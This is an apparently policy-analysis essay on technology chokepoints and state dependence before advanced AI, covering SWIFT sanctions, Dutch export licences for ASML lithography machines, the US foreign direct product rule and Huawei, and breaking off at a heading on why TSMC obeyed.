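# Technology Chokepoints and State Dependence Before Advanced AI

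## How control of a network becomes power over states

A technology chokepoint is a point in a shared technical or economic network that other countries cannot easily bypass. Whoever controls it can watch what passes through and block it. For example, a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, the US government runs the GPS satellites, and China refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and electric motors. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) named the subject in *Weaponized Interdependence*. The term means using a privileged position in such a network to coerce other states or gather information on them. Research began with bank payments and the internet and soon expanded to telecoms equipment, gas pipelines and fighter aircraft.

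*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", under which the first actor to build sufficiently powerful AI could stop every rival programme by force and make its lead permanent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit, argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. The same reasoning seems to apply to a state that used such AI to rule other states, even with good intentions.

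One reply is that states already tolerate one power's technological control, and supremacy in AI would only be more of it. Pearson's *Evaluating American Hegemony* quotes Hubert Védrine, French foreign minister from 1997 to 2002, calling the United States a "hyperpower", predominant in economic, technological, military and monetary affairs. Most governments still went on banking and computing through American systems. Whether the reply is right depends on whether one power really controls each technology, how much harm it could do with that control, and whether other states accept it by choice or because they have no alternative.

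### Why networks grow hubs

A network consists of nodes, such as banks, servers or factories, and the ties between them, which carry money, data or goods. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. In large economic networks, a few nodes usually have a very high degree and most have a low one. Farrell and Newman attribute this inequality to the way networks grow and do not assume that anyone planned it.

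Newcomers to a network tend to link to nodes that already have many links, a pattern that network scientists call preferential attachment. In the simplest model, the probability that a newcomer's next tie goes to a given node is k/K, where k is the number of ties the node already has and K is the sum of k over all nodes. A bank with 200 correspondent banks is then 100 times as likely to gain the next one as a bank with two, so leads that began as accidents of timing persist and widen.

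Network effects also create hubs, points through which most connections or supplies must pass. A messaging service is worth more to each user the more users it has, so people choose the one that others have already chosen. Providers save money by routing traffic through a central point instead of maintaining a separate line between every pair of users. Firms at the centre also see more of the business and learn faster, and others connect to them to share in what they learn.

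Leaving a hub is hard because it takes coordination with other users. Farrell and Newman give the example of Facebook, where a user who prefers a rival service gains little by moving alone. A challenger has to offer something better and also persuade many users to switch at about the same time. They argue that this pattern reinforces itself over the short and medium term, but that hubs need not last forever, because states stay only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

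Many of the hubs lie under US jurisdiction partly because they formed during the latest wave of globalisation, when the United States and its allies led the relevant innovation. Hubs that already had the most connections then attracted more, which preserved the early lead. For the most part, companies built these networks to cut costs and win markets, and governments later noticed that they could use them as instruments of power.

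That history also helps explain why other states joined. Drezner (2021), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, points out that the US stood at the centre of world capital markets long before it made much use of financial sanctions, and that Treasury officials at first resisted them as counterproductive. Those years of restraint reassured other states, as did the fact that private firms and non-profit bodies ran the networks. Potential customers have been warier where a state visibly runs the infrastructure, as Russia does through the gas company Gazprom, and Drezner counts fewer successes for coercion in such cases.

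### Watching and cutting off

Control of a hub gives a state two powers. The first is to gather information from what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers could see everyone. The second, the chokepoint effect, is to deny others the use of the hub or penalise them for using it. Both powers are older than computers. Before the First World War, the City of London handled so much of the world's trade, finance and insurance that British planners could see where strategic goods were going and how Britain might interrupt their flow. Britain also had a near monopoly on the communications that trade relied on, and Germany tried to develop wireless to get round British submarine cables.

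To use either effect, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, so that the people who run it have to obey. It also needs a domestic law that permits the order and an agency that can carry it out. No norm or interest at home can be strong enough to prevent it. The European Union has a large market and hosts important hubs, but it has no counterpart to the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers American sanctions, and its members have had to agree unanimously on formal financial sanctions. The United States also meets these conditions unevenly. Farrell and Newman found that it used the internet for vast surveillance but lacked the institutions, and mostly the wish, to cut other states off from it.

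SWIFT shows both effects. It is a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It sent its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury decided that it could enforce subpoenas against SWIFT, which kept a copy of its data in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly searched the records for terrorist finance. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. In March the EU prohibited the service, and SWIFT disconnected the banks, including Iran's central bank. The EU lifted the ban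 as part of the later nuclear agreement. When the United States left that agreement in 2018 and threatened SWIFT with sanctions, the EU objected, but SWIFT cut off key Iranian institutions anyway, citing the stability of the financial system.

The events of 2018 fit the first condition, jurisdiction over the hub, less neatly than those of 2012. Farrell and Newman had thought that the United States might struggle to act alone against concerted European opposition, because SWIFT's main seat is in Europe. In fact, a US threat was enough to make SWIFT comply. It seems that a state can command a hub outside its territory if the hub or the firms that own it have enough to lose inside that territory, so "jurisdiction" has to cover such hubs too.

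Control of a network gives a different kind of power from that of a large market or of a supplier over a single customer. Losing SWIFT made it harder for Iranian banks to deal with nearly everybody. If the United States and the EU had been able to close only their own markets to Iran, those banks could have looked for partners elsewhere.

### Is the dependence mutual?

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave an older, more reassuring account in *Power and Interdependence*, a book from the 1970s. They described a world in which states depend on each other through so many channels that force and threats become much less useful. They also distinguished two kinds of exposure. Sensitivity is how quickly and severely an outside change harms a country before it changes its policies. Vulnerability is the harm that continues after the country has adjusted as well as it can. Two countries that import the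 same share of their oil are about equally sensitive to an embargo, but a country that can switch to its own coal and gas is far less vulnerable than one that cannot. Bargaining power comes mainly from differences in vulnerability, and the less dependent side has the advantage.

Nye (2002), in *US is Not the World's Hub*, accepted that the United States was central to several kinds of globalisation but gave four reasons not to picture the world as spokes around an American hub. First, networks differ between fields, and in trade Europe and Japan offered alternatives to the United States. Second, vulnerability runs both ways, and even the largest economy was affected by the financial contagion of 1997. Third, other nodes matter more to some countries, as Paris does to Gabon. Fourth, networks change as cheap new connections link outlying members to each other and weaken the hub. Nye expected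 the internet to have this effect because users abroad would soon outnumber Americans by 60 million.

Counting users was a poor guide to where the hubs would be. Farrell and Newman argue that a network gained members all over the world while its traffic concentrated on the servers of a few companies. Nye's first and third points have lasted better, because applying them means examining each network separately. Farrell and Newman themselves give oil as the example of a market with too many sellers for any one to become a single point of control.

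The two camps also disagree less than the newer one suggests. Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, complains that the theorists of weaponized interdependence caricature their predecessors, and cites Keohane's own view that cooperation is a process of adjustment through discord. In 2025 Keohane and Nye repeated in *The End of the Long American Century* that unequal dependence favours the less dependent side. Their real disagreement with Farrell and Newman is over how long the advantage of controlling a hub lasts. It is brief if alternatives appear as soon as dependence becomes uncomfortable, but can last for decades if lock-in holds. Nye (2019) took a middle position, warning that short-term gains from manipulating interdependence can turn into long-term losses. In a version of the essay for The Strategist, he wrote that other countries may be unable to leave American networks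 soon, but that their reasons for leaving grow stronger. Farrell and Newman have since argued in *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, that others now do to the United States what it has done to them.

Drezner defines weaponized interdependence more broadly, as any case where an actor can turn its place in an established network into bargaining power over the others in it. The actor may be a company or a small state, and it need not actually cut anyone off. He agrees that a network is harder to leave than a relationship with one supplier. He also explains why a state at the centre will be tempted to use its position often. Ordinary trade sanctions work best when many countries join and no third country supports the target. A state that controls a hub needs fewer partners and has less reason to fear that a third country will help the target, because rivals find it very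 hard to build a competing network from scratch. Imposing sanctions also costs it less, which makes it easier to threaten allies.

Drezner argues that network power makes attempts at coercion more likely but does not guarantee that they work. When he wrote, the Trump administration's financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had brought no concessions, although the threat of penalties did change how European companies behaved. The effects can also exceed what the sender expected or intended, as when US measures nearly bankrupted the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE. He also worries that writers call almost anything "weaponized", and so find chokepoints where there are only trade links.

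Drezner and several of his contributors think that a hub loses its hold through overuse, because each cutoff gives other states a reason to build around it. Stuster is not convinced. He argues that a rising power would build its own networks anyway, and that the United States' mere ability to cut others off should be reason enough for them to prepare. He found the research inconclusive on how much of a hub's loss of control comes from abuse and how much from ordinary shifts in national power. Political philosophers have built an account of freedom on his point that the ability to cut others off matters even when it is unused.

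### Domination, coercion and influence

Pettit, the best-known living theorist of the republican tradition, defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not the other person ever does. The traditional example is the slave of a kindly master. Even if the master never gives a harsh order, the slave depends on the master's permission and has to keep the master's goodwill. Control over the master's power would end the domination. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* summarises Pettit as holding that a state's coercion of its own citizens avoids domination only when they enjoy "equally shared control" over those in power.

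Coercion is the use of power, either by making a threat or by carrying one out. Iran's banks suffered it in 2012. A year earlier they were still sending messages through SWIFT, but Washington and Brussels could already have stopped them if they had agreed to. In that one field, Iran was exposed to a power it could not control, which is what "domination" means here. The need for both governments to agree made the power harder to use but gave Iran no say over its use.

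Influence is weaker than control. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration wrote a framework for electronic commerce to persuade other governments to let businesses regulate themselves. Governments that disagreed could still pass their own laws, and the EU kept its own privacy laws. Similarly, a country that buys a foreign product, however popular, is not dominated by its maker if a substitute is readily available.

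The idea of domination was developed for persons, so applying it to states needs a reason. *Digital Domination* (2025) notes that republican thinkers, including Quentin Skinner, have stressed the need to protect states from international domination, because corporations and other bodies with global reach may threaten republican liberty too. Domination of a state affects its citizens fairly directly, because their control over their own government is worth less if a foreign government can make their country's decisions ruinous. This reasoning is weaker where people do not control their government, although a cutoff may still harm them.

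Farrell and Newman report that European governments have accepted American legal pressure on their companies because they share democratic values and economic interests with the United States, and gain more than they suffer from American "network hegemony". Under Pettit's definition, none of this removes domination, just as a slave's contentment does not. The reply about AI could therefore be right that states tolerate their position without answering the original objection. It would show only that some domination is bearable, perhaps because it covers payments or chips rather than everything at once.

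### Five questions for each case

The theory predicts where power over a network will lie, and the definition of domination identifies what would be wrong with that power. Comparing chipmaking machines with satellites or software requires asking the same questions about each.

1. Who can order a cutoff? The answer should name an office and a legal power, and should say whether one government can act alone. For SWIFT in 2012 it was the EU, under American pressure; by 2018 an American threat was enough.

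2. How fast does it bite? A bank that loses its payment messages is in difficulty at once. A factory that loses its supplier of machines can go on running the ones it has. Speed decides how much time the target has to negotiate or prepare, and it is close to what Keohane and Nye meant by sensitivity.

3. How long would replacement take? This is the main part of exit cost, which is what a dependent state would lose in money, time and capability by replacing the supplier or doing without. It corresponds to vulnerability. Russia and China had both tried to build alternative payment channels by 2021, with limited success on Stuster's account, and European companies left Iran even though their governments had set up a separate channel for trade with it.

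4. What does a cutoff cost the state that orders it? It may lose sales, provoke retaliation or drive other users to look for another hub. A high cost makes a threat less credible, but a government may still carry it out in a crisis, so cost restrains the power without giving the target any control over it.

5. What recourse does the target have? It may be able to appeal to a court, invoke a treaty, vote in a body that governs the hub, or retaliate. Under Pettit's definition the recourse that counts most is one the target can enforce. A concession won by bargaining is less secure: Iran made the return of its banks to SWIFT a condition of the nuclear agreement and got it, and the banks lost access again after the United States walked out.

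## Chipmaking machines: ASML and the Dutch export licences

Chip factories buy their equipment from a few companies, and they have the least choice in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. ASML, a company in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, makes most lithography machines and all of the best ones.

### What the machines do and who can build them

A chip contains billions of switches called transistors, joined by lines that carry electrical signals. Manufacturers build it up in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, and a lithography machine prints the pattern for each layer. The narrowest line the machine can print in one exposure is roughly k × λ / NA. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the rest of the process and is rarely much below 0.3.

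Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* describes the two main kinds of machine. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with wavelengths such as 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The better ones are immersion machines, which keep a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light more tightly. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With k at 0.3, a good immersion machine (NA 1.35) prints lines about 43 nanometres wide, and a standard EUV machine (NA 0.33) prints lines about 12 nanometres wide.

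Chipmakers can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, which relays a report by The Information, puts the limit of immersion DUV at the 28-nanometre class of chips with one exposure and the 7-nanometre class with several. These names refer to generations of chips and do not match the width of any actual line. Each extra exposure takes time, and because it has to line up with the last one, more chips come out faulty.

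ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, mainly because they are so hard to build. A laser hits droplets of tin and turns them into plasma, which gives off the EUV light. Glass absorbs this light, so mirrors have to guide it through a vacuum. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the light sources. Only Zeiss of Germany can currently make the mirrors precisely enough, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. A rival would have to match both suppliers and then win customers among the few companies that make the most advanced chips, such as Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC, which already use ASML's machines. Unlike banks, which stay with SWIFT because other banks use it, chipmakers stay with ASML because nobody else has managed to build the product.

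Other types of chipmaking machines also come from few suppliers. Nikon of Japan is the only other sizeable maker of immersion DUV machines, according to Techzine's *Nieuwe Amerikaanse wet moet ASML-verkoop aan China stoppen*. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers. An advanced chip factory therefore relies on equipment from several countries, nearly all of them US allies or the United States itself.

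### How Washington came to influence a Dutch licence

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes the US response, relying largely on unnamed officials. The United States first looked for a legal way to block the sale. US rules covered many high-tech products shipped to China from other countries if American components made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that its American content was below that threshold.

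The United States could now only try to persuade the Dutch government. American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale when he visited the Netherlands in June 2019. The licence expired unused on June 30. On July 18, during Rutte's visit to the White House, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government granted no new licence in the eight weeks when it would normally have considered a renewal, and the $150 million machine was not shipped. The Dutch foreign ministry said only that it had sovereign discretion over such licences. Legally the Dutch could have refused the American request, so the United States had influence over the decision but did not control it.

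They then had less room to refuse. The United States extended its controls to China's whole chip industry in 2022, and early the next year American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on tighter rules for chipmaking tools. Japan and the Netherlands issued new controls in 2023. The Dutch controls required a licence to export ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000 series and above. According to Mint's *US-China tech war*, ASML told investors in January 2024 that it did not expect to get any of these licences for China that year, and that the curbs would cut its equipment sales there by 10% to 15%.

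In October 2023, before the Dutch licence covered ASML's older 1970i and 1980i machines, the United States began restricting their shipment on the ground that they contained some American parts. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, drawing on Reuters, reports that ASML struggled to get permits from two governments and that members of the Dutch parliament asked what the American rule meant for Dutch sovereignty. In September 2024 the Netherlands brought the two models under its own licence and adopted the American wording on lithography. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had made the decision for Dutch security. Even if she had, the Dutch government regained control of these licences by adopting a rule the United States had already imposed.

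American, Japanese and Dutch export rules still differed. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that Chinese chipmakers had legally bought $38 billion worth of advanced tools in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to Patria.cz's *Akcie ASML oslabují poté, co americký výbor navrhl širší zákaz prodeje zařízení*. The committee blamed these differences, which let foreign firms sell to Chinese companies that American firms could not supply.

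In April 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill to close these gaps, the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act). Under the Senate version, described in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), Washington would have 150 days, and up to 90 more under certain conditions, to negotiate comparable controls with its allies. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially undermine US national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign machines itself. The bill covers immersion DUV machines and names SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC, among others. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland), to attach it to the annual defence bill, which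 Congress has passed every year for half a century.

### How fast each kind of denial works

When a government refuses to let ASML sell a customer new machines, the customer can maintain its current output and keep expanding until it has installed everything it bought earlier. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A sales ban passed now would hardly slow them before the end of the decade. Refusing to sell China EUV machines hurt more because it had none in commercial production, and this kept Chinese factories from moving to the next generation of chips in the usual way.

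Withholding maintenance, spare parts and software updates affects machines that the customer already has. IO+ gives an unsourced estimate that yields at Chinese factories would degrade after 12 to 18 months. EUV machines would probably fail sooner. People who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg in 2024 said these machines need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's parts.

The Biden administration had a handshake agreement with The Hague to limit servicing in China, but the Dutch held back after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, according to two senior Biden officials cited in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden’s chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025). Trump's officials soon raised the matter again with both the Dutch and the Japanese. The MATCH Act originally went further and would have ended servicing at the listed Chinese plants. Eastland reports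 that the text cleared for the defence bill is softer and would require companies to get American permission to service restricted tools. Washington could still order a cutoff under this version, because it would decide whether Dutch engineers may repair restricted Dutch machines in China.

The fastest method is to disable a machine remotely. A Bloomberg report of May 2024, carried by the Bangkok Post as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, made this possibility public. The Dutch government had asked ASML what would happen to TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan, and ASML reassured officials that it could do this. The machines need regular updates, and ASML can force a shutdown as part of that service. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, so the claim rests on unnamed sources. If the claim is right, the EUV steps would stop at once, and TSMC could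 finish only the wafers that had already been through them.

The reported shut-off applies to EUV machines, which ASML says it has never shipped to China. There is no public evidence that anyone could switch off the DUV machines in Chinese factories in the same way. The country most exposed to a shut-off is therefore Taiwan, a partner of the United States, where factories make around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The shut-off is meant to leave an invader with useless machines, and Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, hinted publicly that an invader would find them inoperable. But the Dutch government, or another government able to put pressure on it, could also use the shut-off against Taiwan in peacetime.

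### What the denials achieved

ASML's sales to China rose while the controls tightened. China accounted for about 15% of its equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. For 2025, Techzine puts the share at 33% and Zhang at 29.1%, perhaps because they count servicing differently. ASML expects about 20% for 2026. Sales in euros would fall much less than the share, because ASML's total sales are growing fast. IO+ puts them at €32.7 billion in 2025, and Bakolia, in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*, cites a company forecast of €44 to €45 billion for 2026. On Zhang's figure, sales to China would fall from about €9.5 billion to about €9 billion.

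Chinese firms used the machines to make chips that the controls were meant to keep out of their reach. In 2023 Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company, sold a phone to rival the iPhone, with a processor made on older ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers. SMIC now also uses DUV machines to make Huawei's Ascend processors for AI. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at about 40% for such chips, compared with the usual 80%. At those rates, SMIC has to start 2,500 chips to get 1,000 good ones, while a manufacturer with the usual yield would start 1,250. SMIC also needs more exposures for each wafer, so its machine time per usable chip would be more than double.

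The quality of the best Chinese chips has suffered too. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025. Kwang and Lee cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it performed like the processor of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had predicted in 2024 that they could reach 5 and perhaps 3 nanometres with DUV, but that production would make less and less economic sense.

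China is also starting to replace ASML's machines with its own. bin.ua reports that a state company in Shanghai plans to build five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, while ASML expects to ship around 130 in 2026. The Chinese machines still use some critical parts from Japan, and customers may need many months to qualify them for volume production. China can now build a type of machine it previously had to buy, but not yet enough of them to end its factories' dependence on ASML.

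A Chinese EUV machine is further off. A team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*. The team used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip when Reuters described it. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the government's target for working chips is 2028, but that people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Copying Zeiss's mirrors remains one of the biggest obstacles.

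The light source is another obstacle. In autumn 2026 a Chinese start-up, Landau Flint, displayed a prototype source at a trade fair in Shanghai, and its staff said series production would take another three to five years. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), gives the output of the company's smaller model as just over 15 watts. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts and must run reliably for long periods.

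These dates are the best argument that denying China EUV machines worked. In 2019 SMIC was waiting for a machine that would have let it start learning EUV production. China now hopes to make its first EUV chips between 2028 and 2030, so the refusal seems to have delayed it by most of a decade in this technology. It would then still have to produce the machines in quantity. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint, whom Kwang and Lee interviewed, agrees that the controls slowed China in the most advanced chipmaking, at least in the short term.

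Shah adds, however, that Beijing can fund its chip industry without worrying about returns, which makes it partly immune to the controls. Sales across the whole tool market also support the case that the controls hastened substitution. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The secret EUV programme had run for about six years by late 2025, so it began around the time of the Dutch refusal. ASML's managers, who have an obvious commercial interest in the matter, say that more restrictions would speed up such work. Their warning is plausible because Chinese revenue helps pay for the research that keeps ASML and its American and Japanese counterparts ahead, and a Chinese factory with no hope of getting its machines serviced has less reason to keep them intact. A Chinese competitor could hire ASML's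 local staff, take the machines apart and copy them.

Supporters of the MATCH Act reply that China would try to replace ASML anyway. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, argues in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. China's ten-year industrial plan, Made in China 2025, predates the lithography controls by several years, which fits Stuster's view that a rising power would build its own networks whatever the hub state did. The controls may still have changed how fast China moved. The DUV rules look like the weakest part of the policy because they came in stages. After each stage, Chinese firms could expect more restrictions and still had time to buy. They spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

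### Whose power is it?

The Dutch government grants or refuses the export licence, and in 2019 no American law could have made it refuse. Yet in the main episodes since then, the Dutch have ended up restricting roughly what Washington wanted restricted. Germany could presumably stop production too, by withholding the mirrors used in the machines. Several allied governments can therefore block the supply of these machines, but the United States has set the policy.

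Much of the cost of decisions made in Washington falls on ASML and the Netherlands. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a full servicing ban would cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15% and its operating income by 16% to 17%. American toolmakers would also lose Chinese business, but many members of Congress see a ban on ASML as fair to them because they already face tighter rules at home. China can retaliate against the Netherlands, as it did in the dispute over the Dutch-based chipmaker Nexperia, and its 2026 decrees let it severely penalise a foreign company that breaks a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML could soon have to break either American or Chinese rules.

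Most states will never apply for an EUV machine, but they buy chips, or products containing them, and so depend on the few places that make chips. Cutting off China's supply of new DUV machines would affect these states through prices. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and could not expand that production without the machines. A country with no chip industry would therefore pay more for cars because of a dispute between Washington, The Hague and Beijing, none of which is obliged to consult it.

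The Netherlands is in a better position because it controls something that American chipmakers need, but its recourse against the MATCH Act is also weak. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven." The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insisted after a meeting of ministers on November 30 that allies must agree on controls and not impose them on each other. In CNews' *Готовим меры против США* (2026), a trade expert suggests that the EU could invoke its blocking statute, a 1996 law meant to protect European companies from other countries' extraterritorial rules. The EU last activated it in 2018 over American sanctions on Iran, but European companies still left Iran. Sjoerdsma told parliament that if Congress passes the act, his government will ask the Trump administration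 not to enforce it. The administration might well agree, but it could reverse that decision later.

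## The foreign direct product rule: US law over goods made abroad

In 2018 the United States could not legally block the Dutch sale of an EUV machine to China, because too little of the machine was American. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) removes that obstacle for many other goods. It puts a foreign product under US export law if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment, even if the product contains nothing American. The rule dates from 1959 but was obscure until 2020, when the US government rewrote it to stop a Taiwanese company from making chips for a Chinese one.

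### How goods come under US export law

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology, including those that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. They cover anything that is "subject to the EAR", wherever it is and whoever owns it. There are three main ways for an item to fall into that class:

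- It is in the United States or originates there. An American chip remains subject to the EAR after a German distributor buys it and sells it on to India.
- It is foreign but contains more than a *de minimis* (negligible) share of controlled American content, by value. The limit is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few under heavy embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. For some items it is zero. BIS set it at zero for certain lithography machines in 2023, which is how it came to restrict ASML's older models.
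- It is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself the direct product of such technology or software. This is the FDPR.

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Often a licence is needed because the recipient is on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations that suppliers may not sell specified items to without permission. BIS can require a licence for a shipment between two foreign countries, known as a "reexport", or for a transfer within a single foreign country.

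Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines. If the FDPR applied to everything these factories make, most of the world's electronics would be under US law. Each version of the rule therefore covers only certain products going to certain buyers or places, and BIS can widen it by relaxing either limit.

### One chip through the tests

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a processor, TSMC makes it in Taiwan on American equipment, and a customer in China receives it. The chip never enters the United States, so it is not American by origin. It also contains little or no American content, because the equipment stays in the factory and does not count. Under the first two tests, the United States has no jurisdiction over the chip.

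The result is different under the FDPR, because TSMC used American equipment. It now depends on how powerful the chip is, which BIS measures by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. As Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains, the main controls begin at a TPP of 4,800. They begin at 1,600 for chips that pack enough performance into each square millimetre. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, performs just under 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A phone processor's TPP is usually well under 1,000.

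If the Shenzhen chip scores 5,000, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it. If it is a phone processor, it is too weak to need a licence, but TSMC must be able to show this. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, should check their customers. A foundry must presume that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre class or better is a powerful data-centre chip. Until November 2026, it could usually overcome the presumption if it or an approved packaging company attested that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

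A new rule then closed this route for designers from China and some other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the foundry can now generally clear such a chip only if the United States has approved or authorised its designer. The rule also affects designers in some friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as "authorised", so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

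Within days, TSMC put Chinese customers' controlled orders at 16 nanometres and below on hold until licences arrived, according to a Reuters report relayed by 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. Samsung also suspended some shipments. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that the suspensions included chips for consumer electronics. An industry insider expected Washington to approve phone chips eventually, but warned that the wait could seriously disrupt production. Some non-Chinese designers also had to wait, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. Chip technology of this class is about ten years old and is used in televisions and cars.

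### Huawei

BIS first used the rule on this scale against Huawei. In May 2019 it put the company on the Entity List, citing alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran. American suppliers now needed licences, and Google could no longer provide its apps for new Huawei phones. TSMC could still supply Huawei's own processors, because their American content was below 25%. Huawei also redesigned its products. Analysts at the bank UBS and the Japanese firm Fomalhaut took apart a Mate 30, the phone Huawei launched that September, and found no American parts.

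On May 15, 2020, BIS extended the FDPR to chips designed by Huawei or its subsidiary HiSilicon and made in factories that used American software or equipment. Factories had 120 days to finish production already under way. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, such as MediaTek in Taiwan. BIS ended this on August 17 by covering any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the deal. TSMC, which had earned about a seventh of its revenue from Huawei, took no new orders from it after the May change and stopped shipping to it in mid-September.

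The damage came late because Huawei had stockpiled chips. Its revenue rose from 721 billion yuan in 2018 to 859 billion in 2019 and 891 billion in 2020, then fell to 637 billion in 2021. Phone shipments fell much further, from about 240 million in 2019 to 189 million in 2020 and roughly 35 million in 2021. Part of that drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor because the brand could not get parts while Huawei owned it.

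Huawei returned to high-end phones in August 2023 with a processor made by SMIC, about three years after TSMC's last delivery. The new chip was 7-nanometre class, a generation behind the one TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, 3% below its peak. That year it shipped around 46 million phones in China, about a fifth of its worldwide total in 2019, and spent over 20% of its revenue on research.

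The rule took away most of Huawei's worldwide phone business in about a year, which no tariff or boycott had come close to doing. But it did not break the company, which could fall back on network equipment, a huge home market and a government that wanted it to survive. Few companies elsewhere have all three, so Huawei's recovery is a poor guide to how a firm in a smaller country would fare.

### Why TSMC obeyed

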